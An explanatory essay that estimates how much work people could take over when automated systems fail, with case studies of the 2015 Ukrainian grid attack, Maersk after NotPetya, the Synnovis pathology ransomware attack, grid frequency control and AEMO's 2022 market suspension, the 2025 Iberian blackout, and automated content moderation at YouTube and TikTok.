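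### Ukraine's power companies, December 2015

Control-room staff at three regional Ukrainian power companies could use a computer to operate circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines at substations. On 23 December 2015 intruders with stolen passwords took over the control systems and opened the breakers. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across their screens by itself. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency now attributes the attack to the Russian state.

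The intruders also tried to prevent a quick repair. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. The control rooms could no longer close the breakers.

The companies sent field staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American security training organisation.

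Reports differ on how many substations the crews had to visit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives more than 50. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's body for sharing security information), gives at least 27 and describes the true number as probably higher. It must be higher, because the same analysis lists 30 substations at one company.

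Switching even 50 substations back on by hand is a small job. If a pair of engineers needed two hours to drive to a substation and switch it back on, 17 pairs could have restored all 50 in six hours. The companies do not seem to have published how many people they sent, but three regional utilities probably had 34 engineers between them. Each visit restored power to an average of about 4,500 customers, and a closed breaker stays closed without further attention.

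More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were working the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take about 210 people on 40-hour weeks. The companies probably needed fewer, since SANS reports that crews staffed only the substations that required it. CISA says all three companies were still running "under constrained operations" but does not explain the constraints.

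Most of what outsiders know about the recovery comes from the companies' own staff. American investigators interviewed people at six Ukrainian organisations for the CISA alert but could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS analysts at first doubted that a cyberattack caused the outage, but changed their minds after seeing samples of the malicious software and other data.

The outage was also small. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's national power system as low because it reached few of the country's customers and lasted only hours. The intruders attacked regional distribution companies, so the crews never had to balance supply and demand second by second.

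### How much of Maersk's cargo moved by hand

Maersk handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers when malicious software called NotPetya spread through its network on 27 June 2017. According to BTW Media's summary of Maersk's presentation to investors, the software got in through a program for filing Ukrainian taxes. Maersk kept full control of its ships but lost the use of many of the records shipping depends on, such as bookings, cargo details and invoices.

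At the World Economic Forum the following January, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes him as saying volumes dropped only 20 percent, "so we managed 80 percent of that volume manually".

Two news reports roughly support the 20 percent figure. *Maersk Upbeat Despite Hefty Cyber Attack Bill, Impairment Charges* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2017), a Reuters article, cites the chief executive, Soren Skou, as saying that loadings fell from about 210,000 forty-foot containers a week to 160,000 in the week after the attack, a drop of 24 percent. The Loadstar, a freight news site, reports that he gave a range of 160,000 to 180,000 for the first two weeks of July. The middle of that range is 19 percent below normal.

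Maersk's volume seems to have fallen by 70,000 forty-foot containers over two weeks, or 17 percent of normal. FreightWaves' *Maersk* (2017) gives the loss as 70,000 twenty-foot containers, which would be only 8 percent, but it seems to have mislabelled the unit. It also gives Maersk's volume for the whole quarter as 2.7 million twenty-foot containers, and that number matches 210,000 forty-foot containers a week for thirteen weeks.

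Maersk's *Q3 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017) provides another check on the 70,000 figure. Managers reported that volume fell 2.5 percent from a year earlier and would have been flat without the attack, which implies a loss of about 68,000 containers. However, the market grew by 5 percent over the same period. If Maersk would otherwise have grown as fast as the market, it lost about 205,000 containers to the attack, or a week's loadings. Skou told analysts that he could have blamed the whole shortfall on the attack, but thought the company should have done better anyway. All these figures come from Maersk's managers, so their agreement does not independently confirm the loss.

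Snabe's other claim, that people handled the remaining 80 percent manually, is much weaker. The day after the attack, Maersk could not take new orders, its chief commercial officer told Reuters in a report that Fortune (2017) carried. A day later it was taking orders from existing customers, according to If Insurance's *Global trade disrupted by cyber attacks*. Online bookings resumed on the Friday, three days after the attack, and on the following Monday Maersk announced that it could reopen its key applications, as Fortune reported. People therefore worked without most of their computers for several days, then with a growing number of repaired systems.

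Many of the containers loaded in the first week must also have been booked before the attack. Ships still sailed and cranes could still lift containers, so the manual work was mainly taking bookings, finding out what was in each container and telling people where to send it.

Snabe made this work sound larger than it was. He said a ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers entered a port every 15 minutes, but a ship usually loads and unloads only some of its cargo at each port. One arrival every 15 minutes is 96 port calls a day, so 210,000 containers a week comes to about 310 loaded per call.

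That still makes 30,000 containers a day. If the paperwork for each took half an hour by hand, which is only a guess, Maersk would have needed about 3,500 people on its roster, or 14,000 at two hours each. Maersk had to replace 45,000 PCs, which suggests that tens of thousands of its employees normally worked at a computer and now could not. If 45,000 employees had been able to help, the volume gap would have been between 0.08 and 0.3. Many would not have known how to handle a booking, but a third would have been enough even at two hours per container. Snabe credited employees, partners and customers, and Maersk does not seem to have hired many extra people.

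In the week after the applications reopened, Maersk was still handling a backlog of orders and trying to return its ports to normal, according to Gronholt-Pedersen. It hired extra ships to deal with delayed cargo. Its shipping capacity rose 10.7 percent that quarter, and about one-fourth of the increase was used to recover from the attack. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, which reprints a company statement, reports a 3.9 percent rise in the cost of moving each container, excluding changes in fuel prices, and links it to the recovery work. Maersk put the total cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

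Customers booked some of the missing containers with other shipping lines. Maersk lost that business, but the switch partly solved the problem for shops waiting for stock. World trade therefore probably lost much less than a fifth of the cargo that Maersk normally carried.

### London's blood tests, June 2024

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 a criminal group attacked it with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, and almost all its computer systems stopped working properly. According to Synnovis' *Update on Cyber Incident* (2024), the attack disrupted steps from identifying incoming samples on the analysers to sending out results, and staff went back to paper for many of them.

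A week later, Synnovis could process at most 400 GP samples a day from six London boroughs, down from about 10,000, according to an email to GPs described in The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack*. Processing the normal volume would therefore have taken about 25 times as many staff, assuming that twice the staff could have processed twice the samples.

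Synnovis had asked GPs to request only critical tests, but far more samples arrived than it could process, and it put about 8,000 in fridges during the first week. Testing them at 400 a day would have taken 20 days. Maersk could still deliver a container after leaving it on the quay for a week, but blood does not keep for 20 days, so Synnovis expected to throw most of the samples away.

Synnovis also had no way to send results electronically. It processed about 3,000 full blood counts that week, and staff telephoned only the results outside critical limits. This was a sensible way to cut the work, but a GP who heard nothing probably could not tell whether a patient's result was normal or the sample was still in a fridge.

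NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* and its later editions track how much testing the area could do, including hospital work and GP samples. The table lists these provisional figures beside the changes that Synnovis and the NHS reported at about the same time.

| Week in 2024 | Share of normal capacity | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 June | 10 percent | Synnovis staff worked on paper |
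| 10 to 16 June | 30 percent | Other NHS laboratories began to take urgent GP tests |
| 17 to 23 June | 45 percent | Other laboratories served all six boroughs |
| 22 to 28 July | 67 percent | New software, more SYNLAB laboratories and rebuilt systems |

The first figure is the best available measure of what people could do by hand, but it overstates their capacity, because Synnovis still had its analysers and nobody was examining blood cells one at a time under a microscope.

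Nobody seems to have published how much of the later growth came from each source. NHS England linked the rise to 45 percent to laboratories sharing work, which the NHS calls mutual aid. By 1 July Synnovis had also installed new middleware, the software that passes results between its systems, at two hospitals, and said this let it process more samples at each. The main laboratory's full electronic system came back only at the end of July, and GP tests had not yet started to return there, as NHS England reported on 1 August. Most of the rise to 67 percent therefore probably came from rerouting and partial repairs.

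SYNLAB also brought in clinical and IT staff from its other British laboratories and from 12 other countries, and NHS staff joined them. Some of these people were repairing systems, so it is hard to say how many extra samples the others processed by hand.

GP blood testing was back by 19 September, though staff still did some steps manually, according to Digital Health's *GP blood testing restored three months after Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) dates the full recovery to December, six months after the attack.

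By mid-September the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,146 outpatient appointments and 1,705 operations and other planned procedures. They postponed 814 of those procedures in the first week and one in the fifteenth. The weekly figures are less reliable. For example, NHS England first reported 111 postponed cancer treatments for the second week, and a week later it put the figure at 29. Also in the second week, the hospitals diverted 46 donated organs to other trusts.

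Blood transfusion was among the last services to recover. A laboratory normally checks that the donor's blood suits the patient. In an emergency, doctors can give type O negative blood to almost anyone, which saves laboratory time but uses up a type that is always in demand. The attack increased hospitals' need for type O blood, and by the end of July the NHS had declared a national shortage, partly because fewer people give blood in summer.

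A postponed appointment does not prove that a patient came to harm. The clearest official finding is from King's College Hospital's trust, which said in June 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

### Why the power came back and the blood tests did not

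The table compares how much work people faced in each case and who did it.

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Maersk, 2017 | Synnovis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | Power for 225,000 customers | 210,000 containers loaded a week | 10,000 GP samples a day |
| Volume during the outage | All, within about six hours | 160,000 to 180,000 a week, partly by hand | At most 400 a day |
| Time until normal | More than two months without remote control | About two weeks | Six months for all services |
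| Extra hands | The companies' own field staff | Employees, partners and customers | SYNLAB and NHS staff |

The number of separate actions explains much of the difference. Crews in Ukraine had to visit a few dozen places once each to restore supply, while the laboratory had to handle thousands of new samples every day. Remote control had saved the power companies a lot of driving but had not greatly increased the number of substations, so the job was still roughly as big as it would have been without computers.

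Handling time matters more when there are many items. If a person needed ten minutes to label a sample, run it and report the result, 10,000 samples a day would keep about 280 people busy. With electronic labels and reports, each sample might take the person well under a minute. Ten minutes is a guess, but the laboratory's fall to 4 percent suggests a difference of this order.

More staff would not have solved the whole problem. The engineers in Ukraine needed only a working breaker and a way to reach it, and the intruders had damaged the communication devices but left the breakers intact. Synnovis's analysers still worked but could no longer identify samples properly or pass on the results. NATS staff had a similar problem because they received every flight plan through a single printer. New middleware raised the laboratory's capacity at two hospitals within a month, which suggests that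 a small, separate program for labelling samples and sending results would have been better preparation than a long list of reserve staff.

Delay did the least harm at Maersk. A voyage from Asia to Europe takes weeks, so a few extra days on the quay are a nuisance but seldom a disaster. Most households can manage a winter evening without electricity, though a much longer outage would be dangerous. A patient who needs an urgent transfusion may not be able to wait even a few hours.

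Customers and patients also needed other providers. Other shipping lines could carry some of Maersk's cargo, and other laboratories could test urgent samples, because the attackers had not reached their computers. This is not possible if competitors depend on the same software. NotPetya hit many companies on the same day, including the delivery firm TNT.

People who praised these recoveries doubted that others could repeat them. SANS commended the Ukrainian operators but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Snabe said that once every document is digital and ships steer themselves, a company like Maersk will no longer be able to overcome an attack through "human resilience".

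## Balancing an electricity grid second by second

Ukraine's crews could restore power by hand because each substation needed only one visit, but balancing a national grid is continuous work. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment, and after a large fault the grid can begin to fail before a controller could make a phone call.

### How quickly the frequency falls

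Power lines store almost no energy, so when thousands of people switch on their kettles, the extra energy comes first from the motion of the generators. The turbine and generator in a big power station together weigh hundreds of tonnes and, on a European or Australian grid, usually turn 50 times a second. Engineers call these machines synchronous because all of them on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current at 50 hertz (Hz). The machines slow down and the frequency falls when customers use more power than the turbines supply, and the frequency rises when they use less.

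A frequency drop of a tenth of a hertz is harmless, but a drop of several hertz could damage turbines. Power stations disconnect themselves before that happens, which deepens the power shortage and can bring down the whole grid. To prevent this, grid companies install relays that cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls to a set level, starting at 48.8 Hz in Great Britain.

The energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1 percent of its speed gives up about 2 percent of its energy. That is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

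rate of fall = lost power × 50 Hz ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

Suppose a grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds (GW-seconds) of energy in its spinning machines suddenly loses 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of supply, about the largest single loss that Britain's grid operator plans for. The frequency falls by 1.8 × 50 ÷ (2 × 150), or 0.3 hertz (Hz), every second. If nothing responded, it would fall from 50 to 48.8 Hz in about four seconds, while customers drew 7.2 GW-seconds from the machines, a little under 5 percent of their stored energy. The real fall would be slightly slower, because many pumps and fans slow down with the grid and use less power.

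Even a shortfall of 0.1 GW on the same grid, roughly the output of a medium-sized wind farm, would lower the frequency to 49.85 Hz, the bottom of Australia's normal range, in nine seconds.

### What machines do and what controllers do

When the frequency falls, the grid has to respond within a second or two. On most grids, much of that response comes from governors, devices that admit more steam or water to a turbine as its speed drops. Each governor senses only the speed of its own machine and works without a message from a control room. Batteries can do the same job electronically. This automatic response stops the fall but leaves the frequency below 50 Hz.

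A central computer then automatically sends small adjustments to selected generators every few seconds, and the frequency returns to 50 Hz over several minutes.

Dispatch means setting how much each power station should produce. In eastern and southern Australia, software compares the prices at which generators offer power with forecast demand every five minutes and sends each generator a target. People in the control room check the results, enter limits for the software to apply, and can order a station to run. Hours or days ahead, they also decide which stations must be ready and when engineers may take a line out of service for repair.

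A controller has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong, phone a power station and explain what is needed, and somebody there then has to act. If this takes two minutes, an optimistic guess, the speed gap for the loss of 1.8 GW is 120 seconds divided by 4 seconds, or 30. A controller could press a button in time, but only if they already knew how much power the grid had lost and what to switch on in its place.

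Britain's grid had a fault of about this size on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, it lost about 1.9 GW of generation in stages, much more than its operator held in reserve. Automatic response stopped the first fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz, but another generator then failed. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz a little over a minute after the lightning, and relays cut off about a million customers. People played no part in stopping the fall, but they reconnected everybody within about 45 minutes.

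The automatic correction can also run short. *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes a slow dip in frequency on the evening of 17 June. Demand rose by about 900 MW between 17:15 and 17:30, partly because solar output fell as the sun set, and the forecasts were too low. AEMO, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in eastern and southern Australia, normally keeps at least 220 MW available to correct the frequency upward, but that evening it had between about 60 and 160 MW. The frequency fell to 49.79 Hz and took almost seven minutes to settle in its normal range.

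Few generators had any output to spare, so a phone call would have achieved little, though seven minutes was ample time to make one. AEMO found that automatic response at many power stations had probably prevented a much larger fall in frequency, even though many of the devices meant to provide it were set to switch on only below 49.8 Hz and hardly took part.

### Why wind, solar and batteries change the arithmetic

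Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and do not turn in step with it. Unless their makers program them to imitate a spinning machine, they add nothing to the grid's stored rotational energy. As they replace coal and gas plants, the same fault leaves less time to respond. The table shows this for a loss of 1.8 GW, again assuming a two-minute phone call.

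| Stored energy | Fall per second | Time to reach 48.8 Hz | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GW-seconds | 0.15 Hz | 8 seconds | 15 |
| 150 GW-seconds | 0.3 Hz | 4 seconds | 30 |
| 75 GW-seconds | 0.6 Hz | 2 seconds | 60 |

A phone call is too slow in every row, so having less stored energy mainly affects the machines that have to respond. Batteries are very good at this. If enough of them replaced the lost 1.8 GW within a second, the frequency in the middle row would fall by only about 0.3 Hz, though a battery that is already empty or running at full power can't help. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the grid gained 4,445 MW of large batteries in a year, more than doubling the total. On Western Australia's separate grid, batteries now provide 83 percent of the reserves that AEMO buys to correct frequency and cover sudden losses.

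Renewable plants also mean many more units to instruct, because a single coal unit can produce as much as several large solar farms. Renewables supplied 46.5 percent of the electricity in AEMO's eastern market in the first quarter of 2026. If AEMO's software dispatches 300 generators and batteries, which is a guess and probably low, it sends 86,400 targets a day. Giving those targets by phone, at one minute per call, would take about 60 people calling at all times, or a roster of about 336 by the bank's staffing formula.

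AEMO could eventually hire 336 people, but timing would be a harder problem. Each caller would need the whole five minutes to reach five stations, and the last station would get its target just as that target expired. Many solar farms and batteries have nobody on site to answer. Somebody would also have to calculate the targets, each of which depends on all the others, the limits of the power lines and the latest forecast. Controllers could instead set targets every half hour with about 10 callers at a time, but errors would have longer to build up and the grid would need larger automatic reserves.

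More than 4 million Australian homes and businesses have rooftop solar panels, too many owners for anyone to phone. Rooftop panels produced an average of 4,090 MW in AEMO's eastern market in early 2026, more than its wind farms did. Controllers mostly treat this output as something to forecast.

Some decisions still leave people plenty of time. Synchronous machines help keep the voltage steady, so AEMO needs enough of them running in each region. On 28 August 2025, according to AEMO's *Directions to NSW and VIC Generators*, a unit at the Eraring coal plant failed and left only seven synchronous units online in New South Wales. Another coal unit due to fill the gap was late, so AEMO ordered a hydroelectric unit to run. Controllers may have to step in like this more often because synchronous generators are ageing and approaching retirement, according to AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk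 Review Report* (2026).

### Australia, June 2022

In June 2022 AEMO's staff had to make many of the decisions that its dispatch software and market normally make. Fuel was expensive, several power stations were out of action, wind and solar output was low, and heating demand was high. The market's rules cap prices at A$300 per megawatt-hour when the past seven days' prices add up to more than a set threshold. Prices passed that threshold in Queensland on 12 June and in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia the next day. Some generators then offered less power, which AEMO links to the cap and to their high costs.

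AEMO responded by issuing directions, which are orders to generators to make power available. On 13 June its directions covered about 3.5 GW, all in Queensland and New South Wales, which together use an average of about 15 GW in June. On 15 June the total across the market was 4.945 GW. Between 10 and 24 June AEMO sent 483 notices, including 38 on the final day that only cancelled earlier directions. It sent the most, 110, on 17 June.

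Staff worked out each direction largely by hand. They phoned generators to ask how much coal, gas or water they had left, how quickly they could start and how long they had to run once started. A separate team planned the next day and tried to warn generators by early afternoon so they could arrange fuel. The directions then went into the dispatch software as limits on what each unit could produce.

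At first the software overrode some of these limits when they conflicted with its other rules. From about 16 June staff mostly used a different setting, which keeps a unit's target at its last measured output. The setting is meant for units that fail to follow instructions, and staff applied it to these generators so that the software would work around them.

There were also so many limits that the software sometimes could not meet all of them at once, so it could not produce a valid price. It can often solve this by relaxing a limit automatically, but if that fails, staff have to find the conflict and fix it by hand. They normally do this for one or two five-minute intervals a year, and they had not done it at all in the previous 12 months. In June 2022, about 200 intervals needed manual fixes in three days, almost a quarter of the total. AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022) puts the share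 as high as 50 percent at times.

AEMO called this unmanageable, and it probably was at the time. If each conflict took an hour to resolve, which is only a guess, 67 a day would keep about 11 people busy and need a roster of about 16. AEMO could have trained that many people in a few months but not over three days in a crisis. Directions also made the market's forecasts less reliable, which made it harder for generators to plan, so AEMO had to issue still more directions.

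AEMO suspended the market just after 14:00 on 15 June and replaced calculated prices with a published schedule based on prices from earlier weeks. This reduced the work to be done with unusually little disruption. Unlike a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which stops the trading that investors want, the suspension stopped only the price calculation, and customers kept their electricity. Losing the calculated prices made little difference because nearly all of them would have been above the cap.

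The dispatch software kept running throughout the suspension, and generators mostly received their targets electronically as usual. AEMO paid for emergency reserves on three evenings and asked people in New South Wales to use less power where they safely could. It avoided cutting off any customers against their will, but estimated that without its directions and other measures the shortfall could at times have reached a third of winter peak demand. It lifted the suspension on 24 June.

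Controllers came close to failure at least once. At about 06:00 on 13 June, with little warning, Queensland ran short of spare generation. AEMO ordered 938 MW of extra capacity between 06:00 and 07:30, but many of the generators didn't start to raise their output until about 06:55. For about an hour, the lines from New South Wales carried too much power to stay within safe limits if Queensland's largest generator had failed. AEMO judged that cutting off customers by hand, which would have taken about 15 minutes, would not have helped much sooner than the generators. The largest generator did not fail, so nobody lost power.

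If it had failed during that hour, 15 minutes would have been far too slow. Controllers can accept such a risk for an hour because relays and governors remain in place, and both still worked in June 2022. The episode is therefore good evidence that people can, with great effort, spend more than a week choosing which power stations run when working software carries out their choices, but it is weak evidence about what they could do without that software.

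### When controllers lose sight of the grid

Control rooms depend on SCADA, the system that collects measurements from substations and power stations and carries commands back to them. When it fails, controllers don't know how much power each line is carrying, and the central computer cannot correct the frequency properly. Governors keep working because each one measures the speed of its own turbine.

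AEMO lost all its SCADA data on 24 January 2021 (*Final Report*, 2021). Smaller failures followed in single regions. On 1 March 2022 data from Tasmania stopped, and within two minutes of telling the market, AEMO asked the local network company to keep the island's grid secure (*Preliminary Report*, 2022). Later that afternoon it checked with the network company and the main generator that Tasmania had enough local reserves to cope if its undersea cable to the mainland failed. People who knew the local grid could do this by phone because Tasmania is small and a few companies run most of the grid.

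On 17 March 2023 AEMO suspended the New South Wales market after another SCADA failure, according to notices reproduced on WattClarity, a website about the Australian market. AEMO lifted the suspension within an hour. The following month network equipment failed at both the main and backup data centres of AusNet, which owns Victoria's transmission lines. AEMO's *Final Report* (2024) describes a loss of data from every transmission asset in the state and a market suspension that lasted into the next day. As with the British flight plan software, the backup failed along with the main system. The links to neighbouring regions kept working, so Victoria remained part of a much larger grid whose controllers could still see most of it.

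AEMO suspended the market in these regions because it could no longer calculate valid prices. Power kept flowing because generators could hold their output steady and governors made small adjustments. This works for a few hours on a calm day. It becomes more dangerous as demand drifts away from the last set of targets, or if a line fails and nobody in the control room can see it.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

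On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The first power plants disconnected at 12:32, and the collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final findings of a 49-expert panel led by people from two unaffected grid companies.

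Voltage problems came first in the Iberian blackout, so the formula for falling frequency doesn't explain it. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026) reports the expert panel's finding that this was the first blackout of its kind caused by excessive voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little energy stored in spinning machines. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also blamed voltage control and not renewables.

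Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Long lines that carry little power push the voltage up. Generators and other equipment can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage still rises too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage. The lines then carry even less power, and less equipment is left to hold the voltage down, so it rises further and more plants disconnect.

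A controller who needed one minute to understand this would have had a speed gap of 60 divided by 90, or about 0.7. The gap was larger for anyone who waited until the danger was obvious, because the disconnections began small and accelerated, leaving far less than 90 seconds. Cutting off customers, the usual emergency measure, would also have been wrong. It helps when the frequency falls, but it reduces the power the lines carry and so raises the voltage.

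Controllers had much more time to act before 12:32. Twice in the previous half hour, power flows swung back and forth for several minutes. Controllers calmed these oscillations by reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into service, both of which also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel lists the oscillations among the causes, along with gaps in voltage and reactive power control and differences in how operators regulate voltage.

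The best opportunity to save the grid probably came the evening before. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that the grid company, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten synchronous plants to help control the voltage that day. One dropped out the previous evening, and the company did not replace it. Red Eléctrica replied that its plan was sufficient and that some plants had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. A tenth plant might not have saved the grid. But a cold power plant can take hours to start, so controllers had to decide long before the first oscillation, when they had time to do so carefully.

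### What people could take over

No national grid has ever relied on people for the response in the first few seconds. James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine in 1788, almost a century before the first public power stations opened, so there is no earlier manual method to return to. Reducing demand would make this response harder, because a grid serving only a few essential customers would have fewer machines turning and each power station would supply a larger share of the total. If such a grid had 15 GW-seconds of stored energy and lost a 0.5 GW plant, the frequency would fall by 0.83 Hz a second and reach 48.8 Hz in about a second and a half.

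The automatic correction is different, because people once did it. From 1916 the American inventor Henry Warren sold power stations a clock with two hands, one driven by a pendulum and the other by the station's own current. An operator watched the hands and adjusted the generators to keep them together. A controller could do something similar now by telephoning a few large, flexible power stations, such as hydroelectric dams. The frequency would vary more than it does today, and the automatic response would have to cover the difference, so the grid would need more reserves.

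Controllers also used to dispatch power stations by phone, when a grid had dozens of large stations and few small ones. They could do so again for the largest stations and leave wind farms, solar farms and batteries at fixed settings. This would waste fuel and some renewable power, since nobody could find the cheapest combination by hand every five minutes. It would work better if the companies practised it and kept phone lines that didn't share a network with SCADA. But as coal plants close, there will be fewer large stations to phone, and more of the supply will come from unstaffed sites.

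People still lead the restart of a grid after a total blackout. They begin with stations that can start without outside power, or with a neighbouring country's supply, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that no block pulls the frequency down too far. Spain and Portugal used power from France and Morocco to restart. Portugal had its power back in 12 hours and Spain in about 16.

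## Content moderation by people and by machines

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules, such as scams, threats and child abuse images, and removing them or limiting who sees them. People who moderate a large social media platform usually have enough time for each decision, which grid controllers often lack, but they have far too many decisions to make.

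### Screening, decisions and appeals

Software screens every upload and flags posts that look like violations, and users report others. A reviewer or another program then decides whether each flagged post breaks a rule. If the platform removes a post, the person who uploaded it can appeal, and the platform looks at it again.

TikTok's users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them and reinstated about 6.3 million after successful appeals. That is about 30 removals and one reinstatement for every 6,700 videos published.

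"Resume" therefore means something different at each stage. Nobody has ever screened uploads by hand at this scale, so there is no human process to restore. People made many of the decisions on flagged posts until recently, and could do so again if platforms still had enough reviewers. They have never entirely stopped deciding appeals. 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* (2026) reports that TikTok's safety staff still review complex and disputed cases, including some that users report.

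Reviewers also depend on the screening software to find most of their work. Of the videos TikTok removed, it took down 99.5 percent before any user had reported them, which leaves fewer than a million that users reported first. If the software failed, more bad videos would stay up, and users would have to see each one before they could report it.

### YouTube without its reviewers, 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The company had previously put their number at roughly 10,000, according to Tubefilter. Normally its software flagged videos for people to assess, and each quarter the reviewers cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos.

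YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between two approaches. The company could act only on as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let software remove videos without a human check and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first. It described this as more than double, though these two figures give a ratio of 1.9. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Some of the additional videos it removed showed harmless dares and challenges.

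YouTube received about 325,000 appeals in the second quarter, up from about 166,000 in the first, and reinstated about 160,000 videos, up from about 41,000. These counts are consistent with the company's report that people appealed under 3 percent of removals and that the share of successful appeals rose from 25 to 50 percent.

Reinstated videos therefore rose from about 0.7 percent of removals to 1.4 percent. The share of mistakes was probably higher in both quarters, because most uploaders never appeal a removal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42 percent of the removed videos had no views and another 24 percent had ten or fewer, so many uploaders may not have cared. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a creator losing their channel, for most removals that no person had reviewed. This was fairer to creators but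 gave them less reason to appeal.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. He said people made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. The return was fairly easy because the reviewers had been away only about six months and YouTube had kept a workforce to recall. A platform that had dismissed its reviewers would have had to recruit and train new ones first.

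The episode is good evidence that human review improved YouTube's decisions. The success rate of appeals doubled, which is hard to explain otherwise, although YouTube also assigned extra staff to them, who may have granted appeals more readily.

The software screened every upload throughout, and the reviewers came back to judge a selection of what it flagged, so their return doesn't show that people could handle the full volume. YouTube removed 2 billion comments that quarter. At five seconds each, reading just those comments would have taken about 7,100 people, most of the workforce it had before the pandemic.

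### What TikTok's accuracy figures measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the required contents, including the number of removals, the error rate of automated systems, and the qualifications and languages of the moderation teams. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template makes it easier to compare platforms, but harder to compare a platform's new reports with its earlier ones.

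TikTok reported removing about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in those six months. Social Media Today, quoting the report, says that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content without human review and that 97.6 percent of their decisions proved correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives the same three figures and adds that the total covers videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments.

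Those additions probably explain most of the apparent rise from the previous half-year. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, all for breaches of the Community Guidelines, with an accuracy of 99.2 percent. The later total is four times as large, but TikTok's European audience grew only from 169 million to 178 million. The fall in accuracy from 99.2 to 97.6 percent may also come from the change in what was counted.

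At 97.6 percent accuracy, automated systems that removed 105 million items, or 93.8 percent of the total, would have wrongly removed about 2.5 million, or nearly 14,000 a day. In the sentence that Social Media Today quotes, TikTok does not explain who confirmed which decisions were correct, and a check by the same software would be much weaker evidence of accuracy than a check by a person.

The figure also covers only the posts that the software acted on, not harmful posts that it missed. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body where EU users can challenge a platform's decision, sees both kinds of mistake. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of nearly 600 cases about removed posts, and in 63 percent of more than 2,100 cases about posts left up.

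These percentages are not error rates, because people mostly bring cases in which they think the platform was wrong. TikTok lost 41 of the 83 cases about its removals, but its accuracy could still be 97.6 percent if only the worst-treated users complained. However, 2,100 examined complaints about posts left up show that users find a kind of error that TikTok's accuracy figure cannot include.

The centre's work was limited by more than its own staff. In more than 7,000 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. The centre took 65 days on average to decide a case, and its decisions do not bind the platforms.

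### How many people each stage would need

TikTok's worldwide figures for the second quarter of 2026 are the most useful for estimating staffing needs, because they include the number of uploads. They show that TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos, but not how many appeals it received. If half of all appeals succeeded, as they did at YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, TikTok received about 12.6 million appeals.

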